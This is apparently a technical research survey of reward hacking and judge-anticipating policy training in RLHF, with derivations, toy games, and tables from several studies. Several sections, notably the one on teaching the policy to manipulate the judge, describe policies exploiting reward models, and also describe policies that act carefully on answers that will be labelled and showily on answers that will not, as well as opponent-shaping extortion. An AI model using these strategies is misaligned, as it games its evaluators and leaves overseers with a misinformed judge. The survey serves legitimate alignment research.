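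The corrected policy's success is less impressive. Apart from the cost on $y$, its objective is $w \cdot y - 0.1\,(w \cdot y - U)\,\|y\|^2$. At the peak, $\|y\|^2 = 12$, so this equals $1.2\,U - 0.2\,w \cdot y$. Near the peak, the policy is therefore maximizing the true utility directly, with a small negative weight on the reward model's score, so we would expect it to find the peak.

### A neural-network reward model, and cures without anticipation

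The next experiment uses 10 numbers, a similar peak, and a reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on the 50 most recent outputs, five of them new. Standard training moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while training with the relaxed correction converged to it. The pattern held across five random seeds. Here too, the correction used the true utility.

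The ablations are more informative than the main result. Gauthier and colleagues varied the reward model and its data under ordinary myopic training:

- Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse.
- Storing between 1 and 500 recent outputs did not consistently prevent it.
- Keeping every output since the start let myopic training approach the peak.

The total derivative predicts this pattern, because the steering term nearly vanishes when the reward model is flexible enough and its data cover the relevant outputs. With five new outputs per round, a store of 500 covers only the most recent 100 of 4,000 rounds, so the reward model keeps losing accuracy on outputs the policy no longer produces. The loop in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* keeps all past labels for the reward model.

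The ablation results matter more to a developer than the comparison with FPO, because storing old comparisons takes few resources and a bigger reward model needs no new theory. Since the ablations ran only the myopic method, they don't show whether anticipation would add anything to these two changes. Full history worked here on a problem with 10 dimensions and about 20,000 outputs, all with exact labels, whereas human comparisons of long answers cover a much smaller share of the possibilities.

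The theory's main assumption, that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, did not hold in the same setting. The smallest curvature was negative at each of 81 checkpoints along the run and went as low as −10.2. Where the loss curves downward, the current parameters are not a minimum, and the inverse Hessian in the formula no longer describes how a best response would move.

Gauthier and colleagues then compared the correction computed with the inverse Hessian to the one computed with the identity matrix. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a mean cosine of 0.956 (1 means the same direction), a median of 1.000, and 93% of checkpoints above 0.9. Adding damping raised the mean to 0.999, but heavy damping makes the two directions similar in any setting.

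This check supports using the identity matrix in this setting, but probably for a reason that does not carry over to language models. The policy here samples close to a single point, with a spread of 0.1 that shrinks to 0.001. All its outputs therefore have nearly the same gradient in the reward model's parameters, and applying a matrix to them mostly just rescales the result. A language model's answers to different prompts are not clustered this tightly. The check also does not test the move to self-influence, which changes the incentive more than the identity matrix does.

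### The language-model experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, and the experimenters trained only a small set of weights added to it. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, already trained to score answers, with all but its last layer frozen. The score is therefore linear in the trainable weights, which makes the comparison loss convex, as the theory requires. The loss would not be convex if the whole reward model were trained. Freezing also leaves the reward model little ability to correct its errors, the condition that produced the worst collapse in the ablations.

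Training ran for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens to a single prompt. Standard training picked the answer with the highest score and adjusted the policy to make it more likely. The two FPO versions added their bonus to the scores before picking, with $\gamma = 10$ for the relaxed form and 350 for lookahead. The reward model then learned from one comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer.

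A frozen copy of the starting model, which the paper calls the oracle, stood in for the human raters. The true utility of an answer was 5 minus its average surprise per token under the oracle, within fixed limits, so an answer was good if the starting model would have been likely to write it.

The experimenters then had each trained policy answer all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw common falsehoods from people and models. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers in pairs without being told which method had produced each answer. Win rates exclude ties.

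| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The large effect comes from relaxed FPO, which developers could not use as it stands. It uses the oracle's preferences on all eight candidates at every step, about 4,000 judgments in total, while the reward model trains on 500. A developer who had those judgments could pick the best of the eight directly, or train the reward model on all of them. Neither option is tested in the paper, so the 63.2% combines the benefits of anticipation and of eight times as many labels.

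Lookahead FPO needs no extra judgments, but its advantage over standard training is slight. The p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence that lookahead is better. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. Of the 817 questions, lookahead won 30%, lost 25% and tied on the rest. On the 59 questions that the paper classes as adversarial, it won 21 and lost 17, which could easily be chance. Relaxed FPO also beat lookahead by a larger margin than it beat standard training, though the margin should be smaller if lookahead were really better than standard training.

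These tests also treat the 817 questions as the sample, so they measure only confidence that two particular trained models differ. Each method had one training run, with one random seed, so it is unknown whether another run would give the same result. Lookahead's effect is small enough that variation between runs could exceed it.

The oracle used in training rewards predictable text, but the evaluation, TruthfulQA, tests for truth. A correction towards the oracle pulls the policy back to the kind of answer the starting model would have given. Relaxed FPO may therefore have done better by changing the model less, if training on short answers picked by a mediocre scorer made the other policy worse. The paper does not include a comparison with the untrained starting model, which would settle this. It also does not report how the oracle's utility changed during these runs, so it is not clear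 that standard training collapsed at all.

The judge, Qwen, was instructed to punish confident false statements, which may also have contributed. Of the ten example questions printed in the paper, relaxed FPO declines to answer four. One of these asks which common vaccines permanently change a person's DNA, and the model from standard training correctly answered that none do. The examples are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how often relaxed FPO declines, but a model that declines more often would do well under such instructions. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

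The lookahead estimate had the same sign as the oracle's for 93% of 3,649 candidate answers, and for 99.6% of those where the reward model's error was above the median. So the last change in the reward model's scores indicates which answers it overrates, at least over 500 steps with a small learning rate. In so short a run, the reward model's errors probably persist from one update to the next, which would make extrapolation easy. The correction changed which answer was picked in 224 of the 500 steps, so a weak setting of $\gamma$ cannot explain the small gain.

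The experiment ran on one laptop in about ten hours, and Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. As of early December 2026, no replication or independent critique seems to have appeared.

### Changing the judge instead

Since May 2026, work on this problem has mostly left the policy myopic and changed the judge or the information it uses. SAVE, a method by Wang, Wu and colleagues, updates the reward model at every step on the policy's newest answers, without new labels. It adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the policy's average score on a given prompt. Answers that score well above that average become positive examples, and answers well below it become negative ones. The reward model trains to push the two groups apart, then scores the answers again for the policy.

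They describe the policy as a generator of hard cases, and they prove that, under certain conditions, a step that raises the policy's score also raises the reward model's loss. Their game is therefore close to zero-sum, unlike the one in Gauthier and colleagues. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%.

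The gains are small but appear on all six benchmarks. However, the labels are the reward model's own scores, so an answer that it confidently overrates becomes a positive example, and training raises the answer's score further. Gauthier and colleagues warn about this self-reinforcing loop, which only information from outside the reward model can break.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It adds a description of at most one new habit to a list. A smaller model checks every later answer against the current list, and each match lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. Descriptions that answers no longer match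 are removed.

They tested this on a policy of 35 billion parameters, in clinical counselling and in story writing, and used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. Training on the reward model alone kept raising its score while the benchmarks fell:

| Task and benchmark | Training | Best benchmark score | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
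| Counselling, MindEval | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench | reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize penalizes a habit only after it has spread far enough for the reader to notice, so the policy exploits each error for a while first. Under Dynalize, the share of replies starting with "Okay" also grew at first, then stopped growing when a penalty covered it. The judge adapts quickly, but neither it nor the policy forecasts how the other will change.

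Baldo and colleagues also tested plain retraining, in which they updated the reward model on the bad habits that Dynalize had discovered and then trained a policy against it. The policy still learned to exploit the reward model, and adding Dynalize still gave better benchmark scores. The reward model had been retrained on only one set of habits, and a new policy can find others. This fits the later of the two explanations of alignment collapse, in which the policy's behavior has always changed by the time the judge has been retrained on it.

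## When anticipation makes the policy optimise the true goal

Retraining often corrects a judge too late to stop a myopic policy from exploiting it, but a policy that anticipates the correction can account for it in advance. In one common set-up, this completely removes the incentive to exploit the judge, because the policy's gradient becomes the gradient of the average label, however poorly the judge models the labels. This result does not seem to appear in general form in the papers on Stackelberg training, so the argument below is a derivation, not a published theorem.

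### Why the judge's errors average to zero

Suppose the developers refit the judge by least squares on the policy's own outputs after every change to the policy. Let $U(y)$ be the label of output $y$, or its average label if the labels are noisy. The judge's score is

$$r_\phi(y) = b + s_\psi(y),$$

where $b$ is a constant offset that the fit can choose freely and $s_\psi$ can be any function, such as a neural network. (The bias term in a network's last layer is an offset of this kind.) The judge's loss is

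$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(b + s_\psi(y) - U(y))^2\big].$$

At the best response, the slope of the loss in $b$ is zero, which means

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*}(y) - U(y)\big] = 0.$$

If the judge overrated the policy's outputs on average, a slightly lower $b$ would fit better, so the fit could not be finished. The policy's expected score after refitting is therefore

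$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[U(y)\big],$$

minus the KL penalty if there is one. A policy that leads maximises this quantity, so it maximises the average label.

The argument holds for any $s_\psi$, even if the network is too small or has the wrong features. There may also be many best responses, which usually leaves the total derivative undefined, but here they all give the policy the same average score.

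In the extreme case, $s_\psi$ is zero and the judge gives every output the same score, the average label. A myopic policy therefore learns nothing from the judge, but a policy that anticipates the refit still gets the right gradient, because better outputs raise the average label.

Insurers rely on the same fact because they want a model's prices to add up to the claims it was fitted to. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) describes when this holds for generalized linear models, which pass a weighted sum of features through a fixed function. That function has to match the loss. For squared error, the matching function leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The result does not depend on how the data arose, so it still applies when a policy chooses its judge's data. The equality is exact only for the outputs used in the fit. With a finite set of labelled outputs, it holds approximately for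 new outputs from the same policy.

The unweighted average of a judge's errors need not be zero when its output function and training loss are mismatched. For example, if a judge uses a logistic function to keep its scores between 0 and 1 but trains on squared error, errors in the middle of the range count for more than errors near the ends.

### The effective reward becomes the label

Gauthier and colleagues derived the effective reward that each output receives. With squared errors, it is the score plus a bonus, $(U - r)\,\bar g^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\phi r$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to the judge's parameters.

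Take a linear judge, $r = \phi^\top f(y)$, whose first feature is always 1. Its gradient is $f(y)$, so $\bar g = \mathbb{E}[f]$ and $H = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$. The first column of $H$ is the average of $f$ times 1, which is $\bar g$ itself. Writing $e_1$ for the vector with 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere, this means $H e_1 = \bar g$, and therefore

$$\bar g^\top H^{-1} f(y) = e_1^\top f(y) = 1$$

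for every output. The bonus is just $U - r$, and the effective reward is

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + U(y) - r(y) = U(y).$$

The judge's score cancels, even when $s_\psi$ is nonlinear, because the offset's column of the Hessian is still $\bar g$. The judge does not have to be fully trained for this to hold, as long as the Hessian is invertible and the policy uses the exact formula.

An example with three kinds of answer shows the cancellation. Plain answers have feature 0 and true value 0, careful ones have feature 1 and value 1, and showy ones have feature 2 and value 0.5. The judge scores an answer as an offset plus a weight times its feature, so it cannot represent values that rise and then fall. If the policy writes each kind a third of the time, the judge's best fit is 0.25 plus 0.25 times the feature.

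| Answer | Label | Score | Exact bonus | Effective reward | With relaxed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Showy | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last column uses the simplified bonus from foresighted policy optimisation at full strength ($\gamma = 1$). It still ranks careful answers first, but showy ones below plain ones.

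A myopic policy drifts towards showy answers. If the share of each kind of answer grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, and the judge refits after every small step, the drift stops at 9% plain, 24% careful and 67% showy, where the judge gives all three the same score. The average value there is 0.58, compared with 1 for the anticipating policy, which writes only careful answers.

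The exact bonus requires the label of every output the policy considers. Practical versions have to estimate these labels, so the result describes the best that anticipation can achieve.

### The careful-or-showy game

Anticipation can also help when the judge has no offset. Remove the plain answers and let the judge score an answer as $w$ times its feature. If a share $p$ of the answers is showy, least squares gives

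$$w = \frac{(1-p)\cdot 1 \cdot 1 + p \cdot 2 \cdot 0.5}{(1-p)\cdot 1^2 + p \cdot 2^2} = \frac{1}{1+3p}.$$

The average feature is $1 + p$, so the policy's average score after refitting is $(1+p)/(1+3p)$.

| Showy share $p$ | Refitted $w$ | Score of a careful answer | Score of a showy answer | Average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
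| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A showy answer scores twice as much as a careful one at every $p$, so a myopic policy moves to $p = 1$ and ends with a value of 0.5. That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The average score falls steadily as $p$ rises, so an anticipating policy moves to $p = 0$ from any starting point and reaches a value of 1.

This good outcome does not meet the full definition of an honest outcome, because at $p = 0$ the judge would still give a showy answer a score of 2. If the developers stopped retraining the judge, a policy that accounted for this would switch to showy answers.

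The judge has no offset, so its average score matches the true value only when the policy writes a single kind of answer, which $w$ alone can fit. When the policy mixes the two kinds, the judge underrates it on average. This does no harm here, but in the similar example with padded answers it trapped an anticipating policy that already padded most of its answers. An offset removes that trap, because a judge with two parameters can fit both kinds of answer exactly whenever both appear, and then even a myopic policy stops padding.

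### Tabular and compatible critics

The theorem of Wen and colleagues, that the Stackelberg gradient equals the true policy gradient, is a special case of this argument, because their tabular critic can raise all its entries by the same amount and so contains an offset. Zheng and colleagues call the theorem's assumptions strong. The tabular critic is probably the strongest of them, but it is unnecessary, since a single offset is enough if the critic trains on the actor's own visits.

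Wen and colleagues attribute the weak results of their Stackelberg version of SAC to the critic being a neural network rather than a table. By this section's argument, a network with an offset is not an obstacle by itself. The more likely causes seem to be the damping and SAC's use of stored experience, slowly updated target networks and the lower of two estimates.

A judge without an offset can also satisfy the zero-average condition if the policy produces only one output at a time. Examples are the critic in the one-step problem of Zheng and colleagues and the linear reward model that Gauthier and colleagues paired with a policy that outputs 50 numbers. If the program had refitted that reward model completely, without a weight penalty, the model's score for the current output would have equalled the true utility. A leader would then have climbed the true utility, minus the penalty on output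 size, even though a linear function cannot represent that utility.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues), an older paper, shows that even the myopic update is exact when the critic is compatible with the actor. A compatible critic is fitted by least squares to the returns from the actor's own behaviour, and its derivative in each of its parameters equals the derivative of the actor's log-probability of the action in the corresponding actor parameter. The critic's errors are then orthogonal to the gradient of that log-probability, so a small change in the actor, with the critic held fixed, leaves their average unchanged to first order.

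For a judge with an offset, the steering term is the gradient of the average $\mathbb{E}[U - r]$ with the scores held fixed. Compatibility makes this gradient zero, so anticipation adds nothing to the actor's gradient.

In the example with three answers, a myopic policy only moves share from answers with low features to answers with high ones. If that shift were the policy's only adjustable parameter, the judge would be compatible, and the value of 0.58 where the myopic policy stops is the best that such a policy can reach. A policy that can set all three shares freely can do better, but the judge's feature contains no information about how.

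Compatibility is hard to achieve. Sutton and colleagues note in a footnote that a critic linear in those features may be the only compatible kind, and *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the condition stringent and hard to satisfy beyond the linear case. A compatible linear critic also needs as many parameters as the actor. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) proves a version for actors that treat groups of states alike, where the critic's error is again orthogonal to every policy change the actor can make. An offset takes only one parameter, but the policy then has to anticipate the judge's response.

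### What breaks the result

The table gives the policy's average score after a full refit when one condition fails at a time.

| What goes wrong | Average score after refitting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | average true quality |
| Labels are biased | average true quality plus average bias |
| Old outputs make up a share $\rho$ of the fit | average label plus $\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ times the average underrating of the old outputs |
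| The loss includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}b^2$ on the offset | average label minus $\lambda b$ |
| Labels use a frozen copy of the critic | average reward plus the copy's discounted estimate |
| Labels are comparisons | undetermined, up to a constant |

**Biased labels.** The policy optimises the labeller's approval, including any mistakes in it. If raters label showy answers 1.1 when they are worth 0.5, the anticipating policy writes only showy answers, although careful ones are worth 1. Only better labels fix this. A larger judge or more frequent refitting does not help, because the judge already predicts the labels correctly.

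**Old outputs.** Developers often keep earlier comparisons when they retrain. If old outputs make up a share $\rho$ of the fit, the errors average to zero over the whole mixture, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r - U] = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[U - r].$$

The judge can now overrate the policy's current outputs as long as it underrates the old ones. This rewards the policy for making the judge underrate them.

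In another example with the judge that has an offset and one weight, the old data are half plain answers and half careful ones. If the old data make up half of the fit, the judge gives 0.64 to a policy that writes only showy answers and 1 to one that writes only careful answers. If they make up nine tenths, the showy policy scores 1.21. The judge then underrates the old answers by 0.08 on average and overrates the showy ones by 0.71, about nine times as much. In this example, a leader that writes careful answers starts to gain from mixing in showy ones once the old data exceed four fifths of the fit.

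As $\rho$ approaches 1, the policy has almost no influence on the judge, and anticipation gives the same update as myopic training against a frozen judge. In the neural-network experiment of Gauthier and colleagues, five of the 50 training outputs were new in each round, which gives a factor of nine, although the other 45 came from recent rounds and probably resembled the new ones. Keeping the full history, which rescued the myopic policy in that experiment, would raise the factor to almost 4,000 by the last round. Old data are therefore safe mainly when the judge is flexible enough to fit them, because the factor then has no underrating to multiply.

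The result would hold again if each old output were weighted by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the earlier policy was, though these weights become erratic when the policy has changed a lot. Gauthier and colleagues mention earlier work that trains reward models with such weights.

A penalty on the offset $b$ lowers the average score by $\lambda b$, so the policy gains a little from behaviour that makes $b$ smaller. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $b = 5$, the score falls by only 0.005. Exempting the offset from the penalty removes this effect, and penalties on the other parameters are harmless.

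Stopping the judge's training early is probably a bigger problem. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), on predicting insurance claims, describes it as well known that networks stopped early are biased on average, and rescales their predictions so that the average matches the data. Wüthrich discusses shifting the offset after the fit, which is probably the industry standard, and proves that constraining the fit so that the totals match is statistically better.

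A reward model's developers could shift the constant offset in its scores after each update, using the newest labelled answers. This would not affect a myopic policy's training, because adding a constant to every score leaves the policy's gradient unchanged. An anticipating policy would benefit only if its forecast included the shift.

Damping also shrinks the correction. If the judge consists only of an offset, the damping of 500 that Zheng and colleagues used on simulated robots would reduce the correction to 0.2% of its undamped size.

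**Bootstrapped labels.** The result can still hold when the critic's labels are bootstrapped. Wen and colleagues showed that the critic's error in estimating the actor's return equals the critic's average residual over the states and actions that the actor visits. If the critic has an offset and trains on those visits until its labels and estimates both settle, that average is zero. The actor's objective, measured from the starting states, then equals the true return.

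Anticipation can fail when the critic's labels lag. Suppose an actor can move to state A, worth 1, or state B, worth 0.5, with later rewards discounted by 0.9. The labels come from a frozen copy of the critic, which rates A correctly but rates B at 2, so the labels for the two moves are 0.9 and 1.8. The critic fits both perfectly, and the anticipating actor chooses the move to B, whose true value is 0.45. DDPG and SAC use such a copy, so these errors can persist for many rounds. Their stored experience also contains old outputs, which is a further problem.

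**Comparisons.** Comparisons leave the offset undetermined, whereas regression on ratings, as *Poolwise* (2026) explains, pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating.

The offset does not affect an exact myopic gradient, but *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that it can still change the updates of PPO, which learns a separate estimate of the average score. The problem is more serious for an anticipating policy, because its objective is the average score and it gains from any behaviour that leads retraining to raise the scores of all answers without improving any of them.

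Subtracting the score of the reference answer removes this incentive, but the errors may still not average to zero, because no parameter raises every margin between the policy's answers and the reference answers. One could add such a parameter, $c$, making the predicted probability that the policy's answer wins $\sigma(c + r(y) - r(y'))$. The usual loss for comparisons matches the logistic function, so after a full refit the average predicted win rate would equal the real one. A policy that anticipated the refit and maximised the predicted win rate, instead of the score, would then optimise how often people prefer its answers to the reference answers. This fix seems untested.

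## When anticipation teaches the policy to manipulate the judge

In the previous section, a policy that anticipated its judge's refit maximised the average label, because the judge learned from the same answers it then scored. In most training, developers instead collect labels on one batch of answers, refit the judge, and use it to score later batches. A policy that accounts for this schedule can gain by writing good answers while the judge learns and bad ones afterwards.

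### The careful-or-showy game over two rounds

Take the judge without an offset from the careful-or-showy game, which gives careful answers $w$ and showy ones $2w$, against true values of 1 and 0.5. It starts at $w = 1$. The policy writes one batch of answers in each of two rounds, and the judge scores each batch as it arrives. The developers refit the judge once, between the rounds, on accurate labels for the first batch. (In the one-round game the policy collected its score only after the refit, which made careful answers the best choice.)

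A careful first batch leaves $w$ at 1, because its labels match its scores. A showy first batch brings $w$ down to 0.25.

| Round 1, round 2 | Scores | Total score | Total true value | Final $w$ | Judge's error on showy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Showy, careful | 2 + 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Showy, showy | 2 + 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
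| Careful, showy | 1 + 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | +1.5 |

The myopic policy gives showy answers in both rounds, because a showy answer scores double at any positive $w$. The foresighted policy gives up one point in round 1 and gains 1.5 in round 2. No mixture of the two kinds of answer in the first batch beats this plan.

The foresighted policy's answers have a higher total true value than the myopic policy's, 1.5 against 1, and each policy collects 1.5 points more than its answers are worth. But the myopic policy gets its extra points from an error the judge had at the start, and its bad answers cause the refit that removes the error. The foresighted policy gets its extra points after the refit, by withholding the examples that would have corrected the judge. The foresighted policy therefore leaves the developers worse informed. The judge correctly gives the myopic policy's last batch 0.5, but it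 gives the foresighted policy's last batch 2, four times its true value.

More rounds do not fix this. If the game never ends and each refit uses only the latest batch, the best plan is to alternate showy and careful batches. A showy batch scores 2, and the careful batch after it scores only 0.25 but brings $w$ back to 1. The average score is 1.125 per round, against 1 for a policy that is always careful, while the average true value drops from 1 to 0.75. If the refits keep all the old labels, the judge takes longer to fool but also longer to correct. Over ten rounds with a full history, the best plan for a policy that picks one kind of answer per round is seven careful batches followed by three showy ones, for a total score of 11.65 and a total true value of 8.5.

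### Answers the judge learns from and answers it scores

These plans work because the policy can distinguish answers the judge will learn from and answers it will only score, in this case by the round number alone. The judge's best response depends on how the policy behaves on the labelled answers, but the policy's score depends on how it behaves on the others, so the policy can behave differently on the two sets.

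The offset that made anticipation safe in the previous section no longer helps, because the data used to fit the judge contains no showy answers. If the offset starts at 0, a first batch of careful answers leaves both parameters unchanged, and showy answers still score 2 in round 2.

If the policy cannot tell which answers will be labelled, it has to choose one behaviour for all of them. The developers could ensure this by drawing the labelled answers at random from each batch, refitting the judge, and only then scoring the batch. A careful batch would then score 1 and a showy one 0.5, as in the one-round game. This delays every policy update until the labels arrive. The policy could also use cues other than timing to tell the answers apart. If raters only see short answers, or only prompts on certain topics, the policy can write careful answers there and showy ones elsewhere.

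The language-model experiment of Gauthier and colleagues could not have produced this behaviour. In the two-round game, the policy gains because training the judge on careful answers changes how it scores showy ones. Both practical versions of foresighted policy optimisation leave out the effects of one answer on another's score, so the experiment is not evidence that a policy with the full steering term would behave well.

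### Riggable and uninfluenceable reward learning

Theorists described this kind of problem before anyone applied Stackelberg methods to reward models. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. Of the setups in this section, this one is closest to a learned judge, though the learning is very simple.

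Let $h$ be the history of everything the agent did and observed, and let the learning process assign a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each candidate reward function $R$. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment $\mu$, which the history only helps to reveal:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A reward-learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over possible histories, is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the learning toward a reward function easier to satisfy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

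By this definition, the judge in the two-round game is riggable. Although every label is true, the judge ends up at $w = 1$ or $w = 0.25$ depending on what the policy writes, because the policy determines which labels the judge is trained on and one parameter cannot fit them all.

Unriggable processes can also go wrong. In one example, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game and which reward function it receives. Normally, that function rewards the agent for winning with its side. Before the flip, the agent may swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

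Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid where the agent plays a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The agent can collect money, worth 10 if the right career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it is medicine. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. When the agent enters a parent's square, that parent's answer sets the reward function. If it enters neither parent's square, each career counts as half right. The mother's answer is the correct one, but the father is closer. The table gives the reward of the best policy that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, found over 1,000 runs per case.

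| What the parents say | What the agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer independent and equally likely | visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
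| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent's training already determines what the mother will say, so asking her only makes the easy reward function official. In the second case, the agent avoids asking either parent, because either answer would replace a half-right career in banking with a poorly paid one in medicine. This case is closest to the two-round game, where the foresighted policy also withholds the example that would lower its later scores. Only the last process is uninfluenceable.

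The repair defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned had it followed a fixed default policy, here walking straight to the mother. The agent's real behaviour then cannot change which reward function is correct. The equivalent for a reward model would be to train it on labelled answers from a fixed reference policy. The current policy could then not steer the judge, but the judge would also stop learning about the answers that policy writes, which is why developers retrain it. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar tension. They expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

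### Learners that shape other learners

The agent in the grid faced a learning process that a single answer could settle, but a judge trains by many small gradient steps. The best evidence on steering such a follower comes from opponent shaping, which studies games between two learning agents. This is only an analogy, because the follower in these games picks actions and has its own payoffs, whereas a judge has labels and an error to reduce.

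The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get −1 each, and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table gives average payoffs per round. "Naive" means a learner that updates myopically.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
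| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The first three rows give the numbers for the LOLA results of Foerster and colleagues described earlier. One step of steering let LOLA, the leader, earn more than its follower, a naive learner, but the follower also did better than it would have against another naive learner.

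LOLA does worse when both players overestimate how far the other will give way. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show this with two cyclists who sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push with forces $x$ and $y$. Each wants the pushes to cancel but prefers to pedal forwards, which gives the losses

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

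Naive learners settle where $x + y = 1$, with an average loss of 0. Two LOLA learners each raise their own variable to make the other lower its own, and with a step size of 0.1 they end at $x + y = 4/3$ with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant, and it comes in part from the inconsistent predictions described earlier.

A judge really is naive, so the more relevant case is one LOLA player against one naive player. Under the same update rules, with a step size of 0.1, the total push settles at 1.125. From then on, the LOLA player pushes 0.025 harder at every step and the naive player gives way by the same amount. The LOLA player's loss falls by 0.05 per step and the naive player's rises by 0.05, without limit. The LOLA player exploits the fact that the naive player always adjusts sensibly to its partner's latest move.

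Their fix, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies the steering term by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks whenever the steering term would turn the update against the direction the players would take without it, and it goes to zero near points where all the ordinary gradients vanish. With this change, the tandem's losses average 0, and the learners still find tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Dropping the steering term is also stable, but then the players mostly defect.

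The safeguard in Stable Opponent Shaping would block helpful steering of a judge along with the harmful kind. In the one-round careful-or-showy game, only the steering term keeps the policy careful, and it has to override the myopic gradient to do so. Stable Opponent Shaping prevents that, so the policy would drift to showy answers.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the horizon from one learning step to a hundred. Its method, M-FOS, treats a whole repeated game as a single move in a larger game. At each move, M-FOS takes both players' current policies as input and outputs its own next policy. Its reward is the sum of its payoffs over all 100 games, during which the opponent keeps learning. An ordinary optimiser finds the plan by trial and error, without differentiating through the opponent's updates.

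Against a naive learner, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the opponent cooperates. It then alternates between a policy that extracts most of the gain from cooperation and one that defects, and the opponent's gradient steps are too small to keep up. The naive learner ends at −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. This alternation resembles the endless version of the careful-or-showy game, in which the policy rebuilds the judge's good opinion only to exploit it again.

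Training the follower to completion did not prevent the extortion. Lu and colleagues tested an opponent that observes the M-FOS player's next policy and takes 1,000 gradient steps against it before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, well above the −1 of mutual cooperation. It played something close to a zero-determinant strategy, a type of fixed policy that ties the two players' payoffs together so that the opponent does best by cooperating while the extorting player gains more. This matches the result that, when the follower is a judge in a general-sum game, the steering term persists however long the judge trains.

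In zero-sum games, where one player wins what the other loses, a leader gains nothing by steering a follower that is already at its best response, but it can still exploit a follower that lags. In matching pennies, where each player picks heads or tails, M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner, while LOLA won 0.02.

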